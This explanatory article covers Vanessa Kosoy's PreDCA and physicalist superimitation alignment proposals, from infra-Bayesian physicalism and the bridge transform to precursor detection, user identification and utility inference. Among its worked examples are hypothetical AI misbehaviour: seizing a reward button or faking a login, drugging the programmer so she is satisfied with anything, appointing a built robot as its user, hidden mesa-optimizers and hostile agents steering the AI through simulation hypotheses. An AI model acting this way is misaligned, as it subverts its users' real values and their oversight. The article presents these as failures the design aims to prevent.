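# Precursor detection and physicalist superimitation as alignment proposals

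## The theory the proposals are built on

Precursor detection and physicalist superimitation are two versions of one proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the first version in 2022 as PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The AI would reason about the physical universe, find in it the program that is its human user, infer what that user values, and pursue those values more capably than the user can. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) presents a later version, Physicalist Superimitation, as a hypothesized protocol. Kosoy has since renamed it computational superimitation. Both versions are designs on paper, and they rest on a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*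 (2021). Kosoy now calls the theory formal computational realism.

The proposals use some standard vocabulary. A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A loss function reverses the sign, so the agent prefers lower numbers. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to hypotheses about the world before it sees any evidence. Kosoy's agents start from a simplicity prior, which favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

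Alignment researchers commonly divide their problem into outer alignment, which is whether the goal the designers specify matches what they want, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained system pursues that goal. For example, a company might reward a cleaning robot for each bag of dirt it collects. If the robot could earn more reward by tipping the bags out and starting again, outer alignment has failed. If the company has chosen a good reward, but the robot has learned to seek shiny floors because shine and reward went together in training, inner alignment has failed. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that arises inside a learning system without anyone intending it and works towards a goal of its own. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both a misspecified reward and a hidden optimizer among the ways alignment can fail. Kosoy meant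 PreDCA to deal with both.

### Beliefs that leave questions open

The usual theory of rational agency is Bayesian. The agent holds one probability distribution over hypotheses, shifts weight towards those that predict its observations well, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The theory's guarantees generally assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. This assumption fails for an agent that is part of the universe, because the agent cannot contain a full description of something larger than itself. It also fails when the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent, because the agent cannot simulate the predictor in return. An episode of AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety research, introduced infra-Bayesianism as Kosoy and Appel's attempt to repair decision theory for such situations.

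An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set and picks the policy with the highest score.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella and knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 70 per cent. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so the expected utility of leaving it ranges from 8, at a 20 per cent chance of rain, down to 3, at 70 per cent. The agent compares the worst cases, 3 for leaving the umbrella and 5 for carrying it, and so carries it. A Bayesian who assumed the midpoint, a 45 per cent chance of rain, would value leaving the umbrella at 5.5 and leave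 it at home.

The agent carrying the umbrella has Knightian uncertainty about the rain, meaning that it assigns no probabilities to the possibilities within the range. If the chance of rain is really 20 per cent, carrying the umbrella loses the agent 3 points of expected utility, but it guarantees an expected utility of at least 5 whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

An agent that averages over the set can go badly wrong. Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses an agent that sees one bit a day. The even days follow a pattern it could learn, and the odd days follow nothing it has thought of. A Bayesian might treat each odd bit as a fair coin. If the odd bits come up 1 only a third of the time, no hypothesis in the prior is correct, and Kosoy points out that the Bayesian can then fail to learn the truth about the even days too.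 An infra-Bayesian can hold a hypothesis that makes definite predictions about the even days and makes no predictions about the odd ones. Kosoy lists a later paper, with Appel as first author, that continues the work on learning guarantees for such beliefs. It studies regret bounds (limits on how far a learner falls short of the best policy) when each model assigns a convex set of distributions to every decision.

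### The trouble with looking out from behind a camera

An agent with beliefs of this tolerant sort can still describe the world in the wrong terms. The best-known ideal agent, a mathematical construction called AIXI, is cartesian, meaning that it sends out actions and receives observations across a sharp boundary between itself and everything else. A cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations. The laws of physics alone do not do that, because they describe fields and particles and do not specify what a particular camera will register when it turns two degrees to the right. So a cartesian hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which translate the state of the universe into pixel values and the agent's commands into the motion of matter.

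Kosoy thinks that this misapplies Occam's razor. Physicists prefer simple laws, and a simplicity prior is supposed to capture that preference. But the bridge rules add a lot to the hypothesis, and Kosoy and Appel suspect that they take longer to describe than the laws of physics themselves. The true hypothesis is therefore long, so it is unclear why a bias towards short hypotheses should lead the agent to it.

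The prior also favours some absurd hypotheses. Kosoy's example to Filan was a towel thrown over the AI's camera. One such hypothesis is that physics runs as usual until every pixel is black, at which moment the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. "Every pixel is black" is a very short phrase in a cartesian agent's terms. If the whole clause adds ten bits to the description, the hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, since each bit halves the weight. A law that singled out the same event in the terms of physics would need a very long description, because the camera is one small object with no special place in nature.

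Kosoy and Appel consider a reasonable reply, which is that Solomonoff induction learns quickly. This idealised learner, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to predict as well as any thousand-bit predictor. That is very little for a machine with a video feed. They answer that prediction is the easy case, and that an agent that must act to learn can need far longer. If it is rewarded only for typing the correct password, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the password's length. Rare mistakes can also matter a great deal. Seeing one towel rules out the towel hypothesis, but no agent can test every event that is simple to describe in pixels. For alignment this second worry seems more serious, because it leaves room for malign hypotheses, through which a hostile agent could steer the AI when it chooses.

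Cartesian agents cannot reason properly about their origins either. Such an agent takes its own existence as given, so it has no need for a theory of evolution, or a history of the laboratory that made it, to explain that existence. This is a problem for PreDCA, which needs an AI that can reason about who made it.

### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside, without privileging any observer, and includes beliefs about both mathematics and matter. Formally, it is a pair (Φ, Θ).

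Φ (phi) is the set of possible physical states, where a state can be an entire history of the universe. Each hypothesis may have its own Φ, so one may describe states in terms of tables and chairs and another in terms of atoms.

The theory also uses Γ (gamma), the set of computational universes. An element of Γ assigns an output to every program on some fixed list. With one program that outputs 0 or 1, Γ has two elements. With ten such programs it has 1,024, and all but one of them assign a wrong output to at least one program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) restates the theory, with mathematics supplied by Kosoy, who is married to Ogren. Its examples of facts that an element of Γ would settle include the value of 7 × 9, whether 13872901381 is prime, and how an exact model of somebody's neurons would respond to an exact description of a sensation. The alignment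 proposals need facts of the last kind, because in this theory a person is a program too.

Θ (theta) is the joint belief, an infra-Bayesian set over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. Separate beliefs about programs and about matter would be useless because they would leave out how the two are connected. Someone running a calculation on a computer, for example, doesn't know the answer or which number will appear on the screen, but knows that the two will match. Filan raised the problem that some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy replied that Γ can assign them one anyway, because no observation could ever contradict it.

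The agent's values attach to computations as well. If they attached to physical states, they would have to change whenever the agent changed its theory of physics. An agent that wanted paperclips, for example, would no longer know what to pursue if its best theory contained only quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel therefore define the loss function over the outputs of programs and the facts about those outputs that the physical universe realises. In the 2021 version, a monotonicity principle limits the choice of loss function, so that an agent cannot prefer a universe that realises fewer computations. Defining loss functions this way is attractive for alignment because it makes agents' values easier to compare. Two cartesian agents with different sensors and limbs have loss functions over different sets, so it is hard even to define what it would mean for them to want the same thing. Physicalist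 agents all have loss functions over the same set, which Ogren notes makes the definition trivial. A user's loss function could then be put directly into an AI, if somebody could work out what it was.

### When a universe runs a program

All of this depends on being able to tell which computations a physical universe runs. The same program can run on silicon, in neurons, or with pencil and paper, so we can't identify it by its material. Kosoy instead uses a counterfactual test, which compares what would happen if the program output 0 with what would happen if it output 1. For each case, the agent takes its set of distributions and keeps only those that give every other output a probability of zero. If matter looks completely different in the two cases, the universe runs the program, but if it looks the same, there are no grounds for saying so.

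The bridge transform makes this precise. It takes a hypothesis Θ about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state, and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). The new entry α is a subset of Γ containing the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. In Ogren's example, if 7 × 9 is 63 in every member of α, the universe has computed the product somewhere. If it is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has typed the problem into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

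The definition needs one technical notion. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than one. Whenever a set in this theory contains a contribution it also contains all the smaller ones, down to the one that is zero everywhere. Because of this an agent can strike out possibilities without rescaling what is left. A contribution θ on triples then belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

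1. Every triple (y, α, x) to which θ gives weight has y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ(s∗θ)) ∈ Θ.

The first condition requires only consistency, meaning that the true outputs must be among those that physics leaves open. The second contains the counterfactual test, whose operations apply from the inside out. The function s replaces one computational universe with another, and s∗θ is what θ becomes when y changes to s(y) while α and x stay the same. Then χ removes the weight on any triple whose new computational universe falls outside α. Finally, pr drops α from the triples. The resulting contribution on pairs must already belong to the original hypothesis.

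If physics leaves a program's output open, then changing the output while holding matter fixed must give a world that the hypothesis still permits. If the hypothesis forbids that world, physics did not leave the output open. In plain words, a program runs if the universe would have been different had the program's output been different.

Kosoy and Appel offer this kind of reading only as intuition and mostly defend the definition by its mathematical properties. For instance, dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back Θ, so the transform adds beliefs about which computations run without changing what the agent already believed. Translating an ordinary cartesian problem into the framework also leaves each policy's loss unchanged, as long as nothing else in the environment simulates the agent. These properties give the definition some support, but other definitions might share them. Ogren lists finding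 axioms that only one bridge transform could satisfy as future work, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

### One program and one lamp

The smallest useful example has a universe with one lamp and a list with one program, which outputs 0 or 1. So Φ = {on, off} and Γ = {0, 1}. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. α has three possible values. If α is {0} or {1}, the physical facts determine the output and the program runs. If α is {0, 1}, they do not determine the output and the program does not run.

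Under the hypothesis *Wired*, the lamp shows the program's output, so the permitted pairs are (0, off) and (1, on). Under the hypothesis *Stuck*, the lamp is on whatever the program outputs, so the permitted pairs are (0, on) and (1, on). Each hypothesis contains every contribution that puts weight only on its permitted pairs.

Under *Wired*, the triple (1, {0, 1}, on), in which the output is 1, the lamp is on, and the program does not run, fails. If s turns every output into 0, the triple becomes (0, {0, 1}, on). Since 0 is in {0, 1}, χ deletes nothing, and dropping α leaves the pair (0, on), which *Wired* forbids. The triple (1, {1}, on), in which the program does run, passes. The same s turns it into (0, {1}, on), but 0 is not in {1}, so χ deletes it and leaves the zero contribution, which every hypothesis contains. If s leaves the output alone, the result is (1, on), which *Wired* permits.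 By the same reasoning, (0, {0}, off) passes and (0, {0, 1}, off) fails. Only triples in which the program runs pass, so under *Wired* the universe runs the program.

Under *Stuck*, the triple (1, {0, 1}, on) passes because changing the output to 0 gives (0, on), which *Stuck* permits. The lamp would be on with either output. However, (1, {1}, on) also passes, by the same deletion as before. The 2021 transform therefore leaves open whether the program runs, which is a weaker result than "the program does not run".

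Kosoy and Appel accept this one-sidedness because a description of the universe can always become more detailed, and the added detail may reveal computations that the coarse description missed. For example, the lamp might have a faint flicker that follows the program's output, which Φ = {on, off} is too coarse to register. Ogren defines a newer, conservative bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities where α is as large as it can be. It gives the same result on *Wired*, and on *Stuck* it implies that the program definitely does not run. It also frees the theory from the monotonicity principle.

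Cases in between get a probability. Suppose the lamp is on 90 per cent of the time if the output is 1 and 30 per cent if it is 0. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, which here is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for one program with two outputs, the highest probability that the program does not run is 1 minus this distance.

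| Hypothesis | Lamp on if output is 1 | Lamp on if output is 0 | Distance | Highest probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wired* | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy lamp | 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| *Stuck* | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The noisy lamp behaves as if it ignored the program 40 per cent of the time and displayed the output faithfully the other 60.

An agent with several hypotheses has to transform each one separately before combining them. Let *Reversed* be the hypothesis that the lamp is on exactly when the output is 0. The program runs under both *Wired* and *Reversed*. But in an even blend of the two, the lamp is on half the time whatever the output is, so the evidence that the program runs is lost.

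The lamp example also shows why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the agent accepts *Stuck* but assigns probability one half to each output, 0 and 1. If the program did not run, the test would allow s to turn every output into 1, which would put all the weight on (1, on), where the hypothesis allows only half. So every full probability distribution that passes has the program running, even though the program has no effect on the lamp, and a Bayesian agent would have to treat more or less every program as always running.

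Certainty has the same effect. If the agent becomes sure that the output is 1, the pair (0, on) is no longer permitted, and the program counts as running even though the lamp still does not depend on the output. This looks like a flaw, since whether a universe runs a program should not depend on what anyone believes. Kosoy and Appel's partial answer is that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned the output, it contains a physical record of that output. They leave open whether this makes running fully objective. The question matters for alignment because an AI that serves a user by looking for running programs should agree with the user about which programs are running.

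### From running programs to agents

A physicalist agent locates itself with the same test. It knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a robot working out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The robot considers its own program with "red room" as the input, and compares the counterfactual in which the program outputs "lift the left hand" with the one in which it outputs "lift the right". If the physical universe differs between the two, then the universe runs the robot's program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts the red room. This test needs no bridge rule, and it also removes the towel hypothesis's advantage, because that hypothesis now has to pick out the camera's pixels in the language of physics or by way of the agent's entire source code.

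In this theory, an agent's own existence counts as evidence. The agent can more or less ignore any hypothesis in which the universe never runs its program, since its decisions wouldn't matter there. The number of copies running, however, makes no difference. Kosoy doubts that this number is even well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear how to count a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

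The test can be applied to any program, not just the agent's own code, and the alignment proposals rely on this. The AI uses the theory's bridge transform to work out which programs run in the universe that a given hypothesis describes. The AI's user should be among them, but most of those programs are not agents in any interesting sense, so the AI also needs a way to pick out the ones that are. Kosoy builds on the 2021 article's definition of intelligence, which is based on how rarely a randomly chosen policy would do as well as the program's own. The resulting agency measure scores how well the pursuit of a simple goal explains what a program does.

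## The 2022 proposal: finding the agents that made the AI

PreDCA combines two tools from this theory: the test for which programs a universe runs and the measure of which programs are agents. Kosoy set the proposal out in 2022, in informal notes and then in a talk. For every hypothesis in its prior, the AI takes four steps:

1. Find the AI's precursors, which are the agents that could have prevented it from existing.
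2. Check whether any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If there is one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Otherwise, decide which of the precursors are human.
4. Infer what those humans value and combine their utility functions.

The AI then chooses a policy that serves the combined values from all the remaining hypotheses. These steps specify what the AI should optimise but are not an algorithm a computer could run. Kosoy makes the same point about the later version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She hopes that some feasible algorithm will approximate the specification, just as learning algorithms in certain simple settings approach the best policy without tracking every hypothesis.

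In PreDCA, the AI identifies the people it serves by how their programs relate to its own, and it infers their values from its model of the world. PreDCA avoids special input channels, such as a reward button or a login, because a capable AI might seize the button or fake the login.

A programmer who writes and starts an AI may want it to serve her. To make that happen, PreDCA has to identify her from a description of the universe, and distinguish her from the colleague who maintains the server, her long-dead great-grandmother, and an earlier AI that wrote part of the new one's code.

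### Who could have prevented it

Let G be the AI and H be another agent that exists according to a hypothesis Θ. H is a precursor of G in Θ if there is some policy σ for H such that G's program does not run under the counterfactual "H follows σ". Kosoy defers the case where H exists only with some probability.

All four agents in the example meet this definition. The programmer could have gone home without starting the AI, and the colleague could have wiped the server. The great-grandmother could have had no children, in which case the programmer would never have been born. The earlier AI could have returned code that failed to run.

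The definition requires only that some policy would have prevented the AI, whether or not H ever considered that policy or had any reason to follow it. A stranger who could have burned down the laboratory is therefore a precursor too. Kosoy recognised that the human precursors might include any human who ever lived, and perhaps some hominids.

A slightly larger version of the lamp example shows how the definition works. Let the programmer be a program H that outputs 1 to start the AI and 0 to leave it off. Let G be a program that outputs 0 or 1. The physical world is a screen, which is either blank or shows a digit. The hypothesis *Open* permits four combinations:

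| H's output | G's output | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | blank |
| 0 | 1 | blank |

The counterfactual "H outputs 1" leaves the top two rows. There the screen varies with G's output, so G runs. The counterfactual "H outputs 0" leaves the bottom two, where the screen is blank whatever G's output is. Nothing physical depends on G, so G does not run, and H is a precursor. (This is the answer from Ogren's conservative transform. The 2021 transform would only leave open whether G runs, so with it the definition has to ask whether G might fail to run.)

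The AI never observes the great-grandmother, but it can still find her because a physicalist hypothesis covers the whole history of the universe. The AI has to reconstruct the past from what remains of it, though, and somebody could burn the records or plant false ones. The usual reply is that such tampering leaves physical traces, and that an AI capable enough to be dangerous should be able to read them. This is plausible for a forged letter but less so for an explosion that destroys most of the evidence at once, and PreDCA gives no bound on how much of the past an AI could recover.

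Detection must also avoid finding agents where there are none. Suppose one program searches a set of axioms for a contradiction. A second program simulates a person in a room, runs the same search, gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction, and outputs whether the person screamed. The two programs always give the same answer. If a laptop runs only the first program, a test based on outputs might seem to imply that a person is in pain. Kosoy answers that a universe containing the person would also run many other computations, namely everything the person's mind outputs along the way. The laptop determines only the final bit, so the bridge transform does not imply that the other computations are running.

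Kosoy adds a condition for agents that do some of their thinking on an external computer, as the programmer might with a calculator. For such an agent to exist in a universe, its source code must run there, and so must the computations it appears to carry out on the computer. She regards this as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, because it doesn't establish that the agent then sees the results of those computations.

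Even then, infinitely many programs would have done everything the programmer actually did, but they differ in what they would have done in situations she never faced. The AI chooses the one with the highest agency score.

### Why the AI cannot appoint its own user

Suppose the AI tried to make its job very easy by building a robot that wants only paperclips and then treating the robot as the agent it serves. PreDCA rules this out because the AI looks for precursors without assuming anything about its own policy. The hypothesis permits possibilities in which the AI builds the robot and others in which it doesn't, so it does not imply that the robot's program runs. The robot therefore cannot be a precursor, because a precursor's program must run.

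A robot built on Tuesday could hardly have prevented a launch on Monday, but the exclusion also applies to some robots built before the launch. Suppose the programmer had built a robot the year before only because she had predicted what the AI would do with it. The robot's existence would still depend on the AI's policy, so it would not count.

The same reasoning covers changes to people. An AI that pursued the programmer's reported satisfaction would have a strong reason to give her a drug that made her delighted with any outcome. In this theory, a person is a program, and the drugged programmer is a different program, which runs only if the AI administers the drug. The precursor is the programmer as she was beforehand. The AI keeps pursuing her earlier values whatever it does to her later, so it gains nothing by changing her.

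This removes one motive for altering people but does not forbid altering them. If the inferred utility function gave no weight to whether the programmer was drugged, and drugging her were useful for something else, this step would not stop the AI from doing it. Protection has to come from her own values, which presumably include not being drugged, so it is only as good as the AI's inference of those values.

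### When the creation is certain

Kosoy noticed a flaw in the definition as soon as she gave it. Let *Settled* be the hypothesis that the programmer certainly starts the AI. This hypothesis permits only the top two rows of the table. The counterfactual "H outputs 0" deletes both rows and leaves only the contribution that is zero everywhere, which describes no world. *Settled* contains no information about what would have happened if the programmer had not started the AI, so the definition fails to detect her, even though in ordinary speech it is obvious that the AI would not exist in that case.

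The usual infra-Bayesian counterfactual, which Kosoy calls a hard counterfactual, makes sense only for something about which the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty. An agent can safely assume such uncertainty about its own future actions, but not about what somebody else has already done.

Kosoy gave some reasons why this might not matter. Hypotheses like *Settled* may be too complex to carry much weight. If it took twenty extra bits to specify that the programmer certainly starts the AI, *Settled* would begin with about a millionth of the weight of *Open*.

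*Open* also has a problem, because it permits a world in which the programmer never starts the AI. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so its score cannot rise above the value of that world, however well the AI would have behaved. Kosoy thinks this is liable to effectively falsify the hypothesis. Although detection works under *Open*, the AI therefore has little reason to prefer one good policy to another. Its choices do matter under *Settled*, but detection fails there.

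Her compromise between the two is a hypothesis in which the AI's creation depends on how the AI would behave. This resembles Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it foresees that the player will take that box alone. If the programmer starts the AI only when she expects it to behave well, then a well-behaved policy ensures that the AI exists, and the counterfactual in which she refuses to start it still makes sense. This describes a careful programmer reasonably well, but not the great-grandmother, whose decision to have children didn't depend on how an AI would behave. Missing her would do little harm, but missing an alien who was running the AI in a simulation could do a lot of harm, because the hypothesis containing the alien would then pass the check in step 2.

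#### Soft counterfactuals

Kosoy's first repair applies the counterfactual to coarser hypotheses. A coarsening of Θ permits everything that Θ permits and possibly more. *Open* is a coarsening of *Settled* because it has the same top two rows plus two others. Under *Open*, the counterfactual "H outputs 0" gives a blank screen and no AI. The programmer therefore counts as a precursor under *Settled* as well.

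To do this in general, the AI takes the part of its simplicity prior that consists of coarsenings of Θ and applies the counterfactual to the whole mixture. This removes any coarsening that contradicts the counterfactual, and the AI scales up what remains to form a full belief again. Simple coarsenings have the most weight, which is meant to stop the result from depending on contrived ones.

At the other extreme, the hypothesis that permits everything is very short and is a coarsening of every hypothesis. Under it, nothing physical depends on G, whatever H does, so every agent would qualify if the definition required only that G fail to run. The definition must instead require that G run under one of H's policies and not under another. Kosoy's wording, that the counterfactual "causes" G not to exist, suggests this contrast, but the informal definition doesn't state it.

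#### Applying the bridge transform twice

Kosoy later proposed what she considered a more elegant definition of causation between programs. Let Q be the set of programs whose running we want to explain, such as the set that contains only G. The definition has three stages:

1. Apply the bridge transform to Θ. As before, this gives a belief about triples (y, α, x).
2. Drop the physical state x, and reduce α to a set β, which contains the outputs that the physical facts leave open for the programs in Q.
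3. Apply the bridge transform again, with β in the place of the physical state. This gives a belief about triples (y, α′, β).

The first transform finds the programs on which matter depends. The second finds the programs on which the running of Q depends, and α′ records them.

Under *Open*, with the conservative transform, β has one member when the programmer outputs 1, because the screen then shows G's output. When she outputs 0, β contains both 0 and 1. Changing her output would have changed β, so she is a cause of G's running. A chess computer in another city, whose moves the hypothesis leaves open, does not affect β, so it is not a cause.

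A result in Kosoy and Appel's article implies that if Q contains every program, this procedure returns exactly the programs that are running, as it should. But there are two natural ways to reduce α to β, and Kosoy was not sure which is correct.

The second transform doesn't deal with certainty by itself either. As in the lamp example, it still counts a program whose output is certain as running, even if nothing depends on it. Under *Settled* it would count the programmer as a cause of the AI, but it would also count the chess computer if the computer's next move were certain under the hypothesis. It therefore needs something like the coarsenings as well.

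The first of Kosoy's main concerns about PreDCA was that its definition of precursors might have major conceptual holes. She thought that confidence in the definition would require mathematical work on infra-Bayesian physicalism in general, and on how several agents interact within it.

### Sorting humans from everything else

The AI next has to classify the precursors it has found. Kosoy wanted a rough classifier that would label humans as benign and non-human agents in the AI's real causal past, such as the earlier AI or the programmer's dog, as irrelevant. It would label as malign agents like the alien running a simulation, who is a precursor because it could have chosen not to run it. The AI needs to discard hypotheses that contain malign agents because a hostile agent could use such hypotheses to steer it.

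The classifier does not have to label every agent correctly. Kosoy asks only that most malign simulation hypotheses, measured by their weight in the prior, contain at least one precursor labelled malign. If a hypothesis contains an alien civilisation with a million members and the classifier labels one of them malign, the AI discards that hypothesis.

Mistakes about real agents would be more serious. If the classifier labelled the colleague malign, the AI would discard both him and the true hypothesis. If it labelled the earlier AI benign, the AI would include the earlier AI's goals in the aggregate along with the programmer's.

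Kosoy suggested several sources of evidence for the classifier. The theory's definition of intelligence gives each agent a score and includes parameters for the computing resources the agent uses. Neuroscience could provide a very rough model of humans, and the designers would probably know a good deal about other AIs. The intelligence score alone seems unlikely to help the classifier much, because the earlier AI and the alien may well both be more capable than any human, yet they need different labels.

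Human-like attackers are even harder to exclude. A hostile agent in a hypothesis can resemble a human as closely as the details of the AI's search allow, so a rough model of human cognition may let it through. The designers could not rely on biology either, because each hypothesis may describe matter in its own terms, and they would first have to translate a test for neurons or blood into all of those terms.

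One of Kosoy's main concerns was whether a good enough classifier was feasible. She said she had no concrete plan for it, since it required inputs from outside computer science. This is a large gap, because in the original version the classifier decides both which hypotheses the AI keeps and whose values the AI serves.

### One user among the living and the dead

Even a perfect classifier would leave the programmer with very little influence. The benign precursors include her colleague, her great-grandmother and almost everyone else who has ever lived. Most of those people are dead, so weighting everyone equally would give the dead most of the influence. Kosoy therefore added a method for identifying the user.

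The method measures how closely other agents interact with the AI. Its measure of the AI's effect on the programmer is the mutual information between what she observes and the AI's action, in a counterfactual where that action is random. Mutual information is the average number of bits learned about one variable by observing another. If the AI prints one of eight equally likely symbols and the programmer reads it, the mutual information is 3 bits. If she laughs at four of the eight symbols, and her colleague can hear her but cannot see the screen, the mutual information for him is 1 bit. For the great-grandmother, it is zero.

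The same measurement works in the other direction, from a person's actions to what the AI observes. Kosoy uses the two measurements to define two causal cones, by analogy with the light cones of physics. The future cone starts from the AI's origin and contains every point on another agent's timeline that the AI can affect. The past cone ends at some time t on the AI's own timeline and contains every point that can affect the AI by then. An agent in both cones has been affected by the AI and has affected it in return before t. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor that is in both cones for the smallest t.

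That Monday, the programmer reads the first symbol and types a reply within two seconds. The colleague hears her laugh and restarts the server at noon. The earlier AI receives the day's log at midnight and changes a setting at one in the morning.

| Agent | What it could have done to prevent the AI | Correct label | Smallest t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Not started it | Benign | 2 seconds |
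| Colleague | Wiped the server | Benign | 3 hours |
| Great-grandmother | Had no children | Benign | None |
| Earlier AI | Written code that fails | Irrelevant | 16 hours |

The cones depend on how much mutual information counts as an effect. If any amount counts, the colleague may enter them within seconds, because the programmer's typing is faintly audible through the wall. A very high threshold could exclude even the programmer. She can see every symbol the AI prints, so her observations carry nearly all the information in its actions, but a camera and a keyboard record very little of what her nerves are doing. Kosoy refines the proposal by fixing t at a value where only the user should be in both cones, say one minute, and having the AI select the agent that stays in both at the highest threshold.

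The search has to be limited to precursors. Otherwise the AI could build a robot that reads every symbol at once and replies immediately, and the robot would become the nominal user.

That limit does not exclude the earlier AI, which is also a precursor. If the engineers had connected it directly to the new AI, it could reply in a millisecond and would easily count as closer than the programmer. The cones measure only how close an agent is, so the new AI would still need the classifier to exclude its predecessor. Kosoy said only that the method relieved some of the pressure on the other criteria. She thought it was probably still necessary to detect malign agents, because a simulation might be designed so that the method identified a malign agent as the user.

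She later changed her mind about how much classification was necessary, and no longer thought that the AI needed a model of human cognition. In the revised scheme, every agent whose causal loop with the AI is tight enough counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* keeps this rule, and describes an AI that is switched on in a room with its user and has a short, tight causal loop only with that user.

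The revision replaces a problem Kosoy had no plan for with one engineers could do something about, but it makes the AI's surroundings very important. If the earlier AI were connected to the new one at launch, or the colleague were sitting at a second terminal, the true hypothesis would contain two users and the AI would discard it. The designers would have to keep every other agent at a distance until the user's loop was clearly the tightest.

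### Whose values count, and how much

In the original version, each surviving hypothesis has a set of human precursors, and the AI aggregates their utility functions. Kosoy left the method of aggregation open. With a single user, the AI can skip this step, but it still has to combine values across hypotheses. One hypothesis may imply that the programmer cares most about her family, and another that she cares most about her work.

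Adding up the utility functions raises a problem of scale, because doubling every number in a function doubles its influence on the sum without changing the preferences it represents. Kosoy's first option was to normalise the functions before combining them, but she did not choose a particular method.

Her other option was a maximal lottery vote, in which the hypotheses are the voters and each has a weight proportional to its prior probability. They vote on policies. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options, such that no single option would beat it on average in head-to-head votes. Suppose that there are three hypotheses and three policies:

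| Hypothesis | Weight | Its user's order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| Work | 0.35 | B, C, A |
| Travel | 0.25 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 65 per cent to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Every policy loses to another one, so there is no clear winner. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3. Against A, for example, B loses by 30 points and C wins by 20, so the lottery's expected margin is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.3 × 20 = 0. The expected margin is also zero against B and C.

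The vote uses only the order of preferences, so it avoids the problem of scale but also ignores how much is at stake. If policy A would be a catastrophe under *Work* and only slightly worse than policy C under *Travel*, the vote counts both simply as preferences for C over A. A hypothesis with more than half the weight always gets its first choice, however bad that choice would be under the others.

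Kosoy's 2023 specification in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returns to summing utilities. The AI maximises expected utility across the prior, using the utility function of each hypothesis's user. Kosoy adds Nash bargaining as an optional step, in which the AI would maximise the product of the possible users' gains over a fallback policy. The product depends on the size of each gain, but rescaling one user's utility function only multiplies it by a constant, so the same policy still comes out best. However, the fallback is the policy that the sum selects, so the choice of scale still affects the result.

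## Inferring a utility function from a program

Summing, voting and bargaining all require a utility function for the user, so the AI has to infer one. It starts from her program, which specifies what she would do in any situation but not what she is trying to achieve. Kosoy's method tests possible goals against the program. A goal explains the program well if few other policies would achieve it as well as the program does and the goal has a short description.

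### Scoring a goal

Tamsin Leake's *PreDCA* (2022), a written summary of Kosoy's talk, sets out the formulas. Let G be an agent, G* the policy it actually follows, and U a candidate utility function. U(π) is the utility that would result if a program following the policy π stood in G's place. The measure draws π at random from some prior over policies:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

The probability is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as G under U. Leake's verbal explanation reverses the inequality by saying that the random policy does worse. If one in eight random policies does at least as well as G, then g is 3, and each halving of that share adds 1 to g.

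A high g is not enough, because any behaviour fits some goal perfectly. Leake's example is a table, which scores extremely well on the goal of being exactly the table it is. The method therefore subtracts K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of U, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies U on some fixed computer. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because it has no pattern that would let a shorter program print it. A goal that describes every grain of the table has an enormous K.

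The difference, g(G|U) − K(U), is the agency score. Leake also gives a rule for how probable each goal is:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

The denominator equals 2^(−g), so a goal's weight is 2 raised to the power of its agency score. A goal that scores one point higher than another gets twice the weight.

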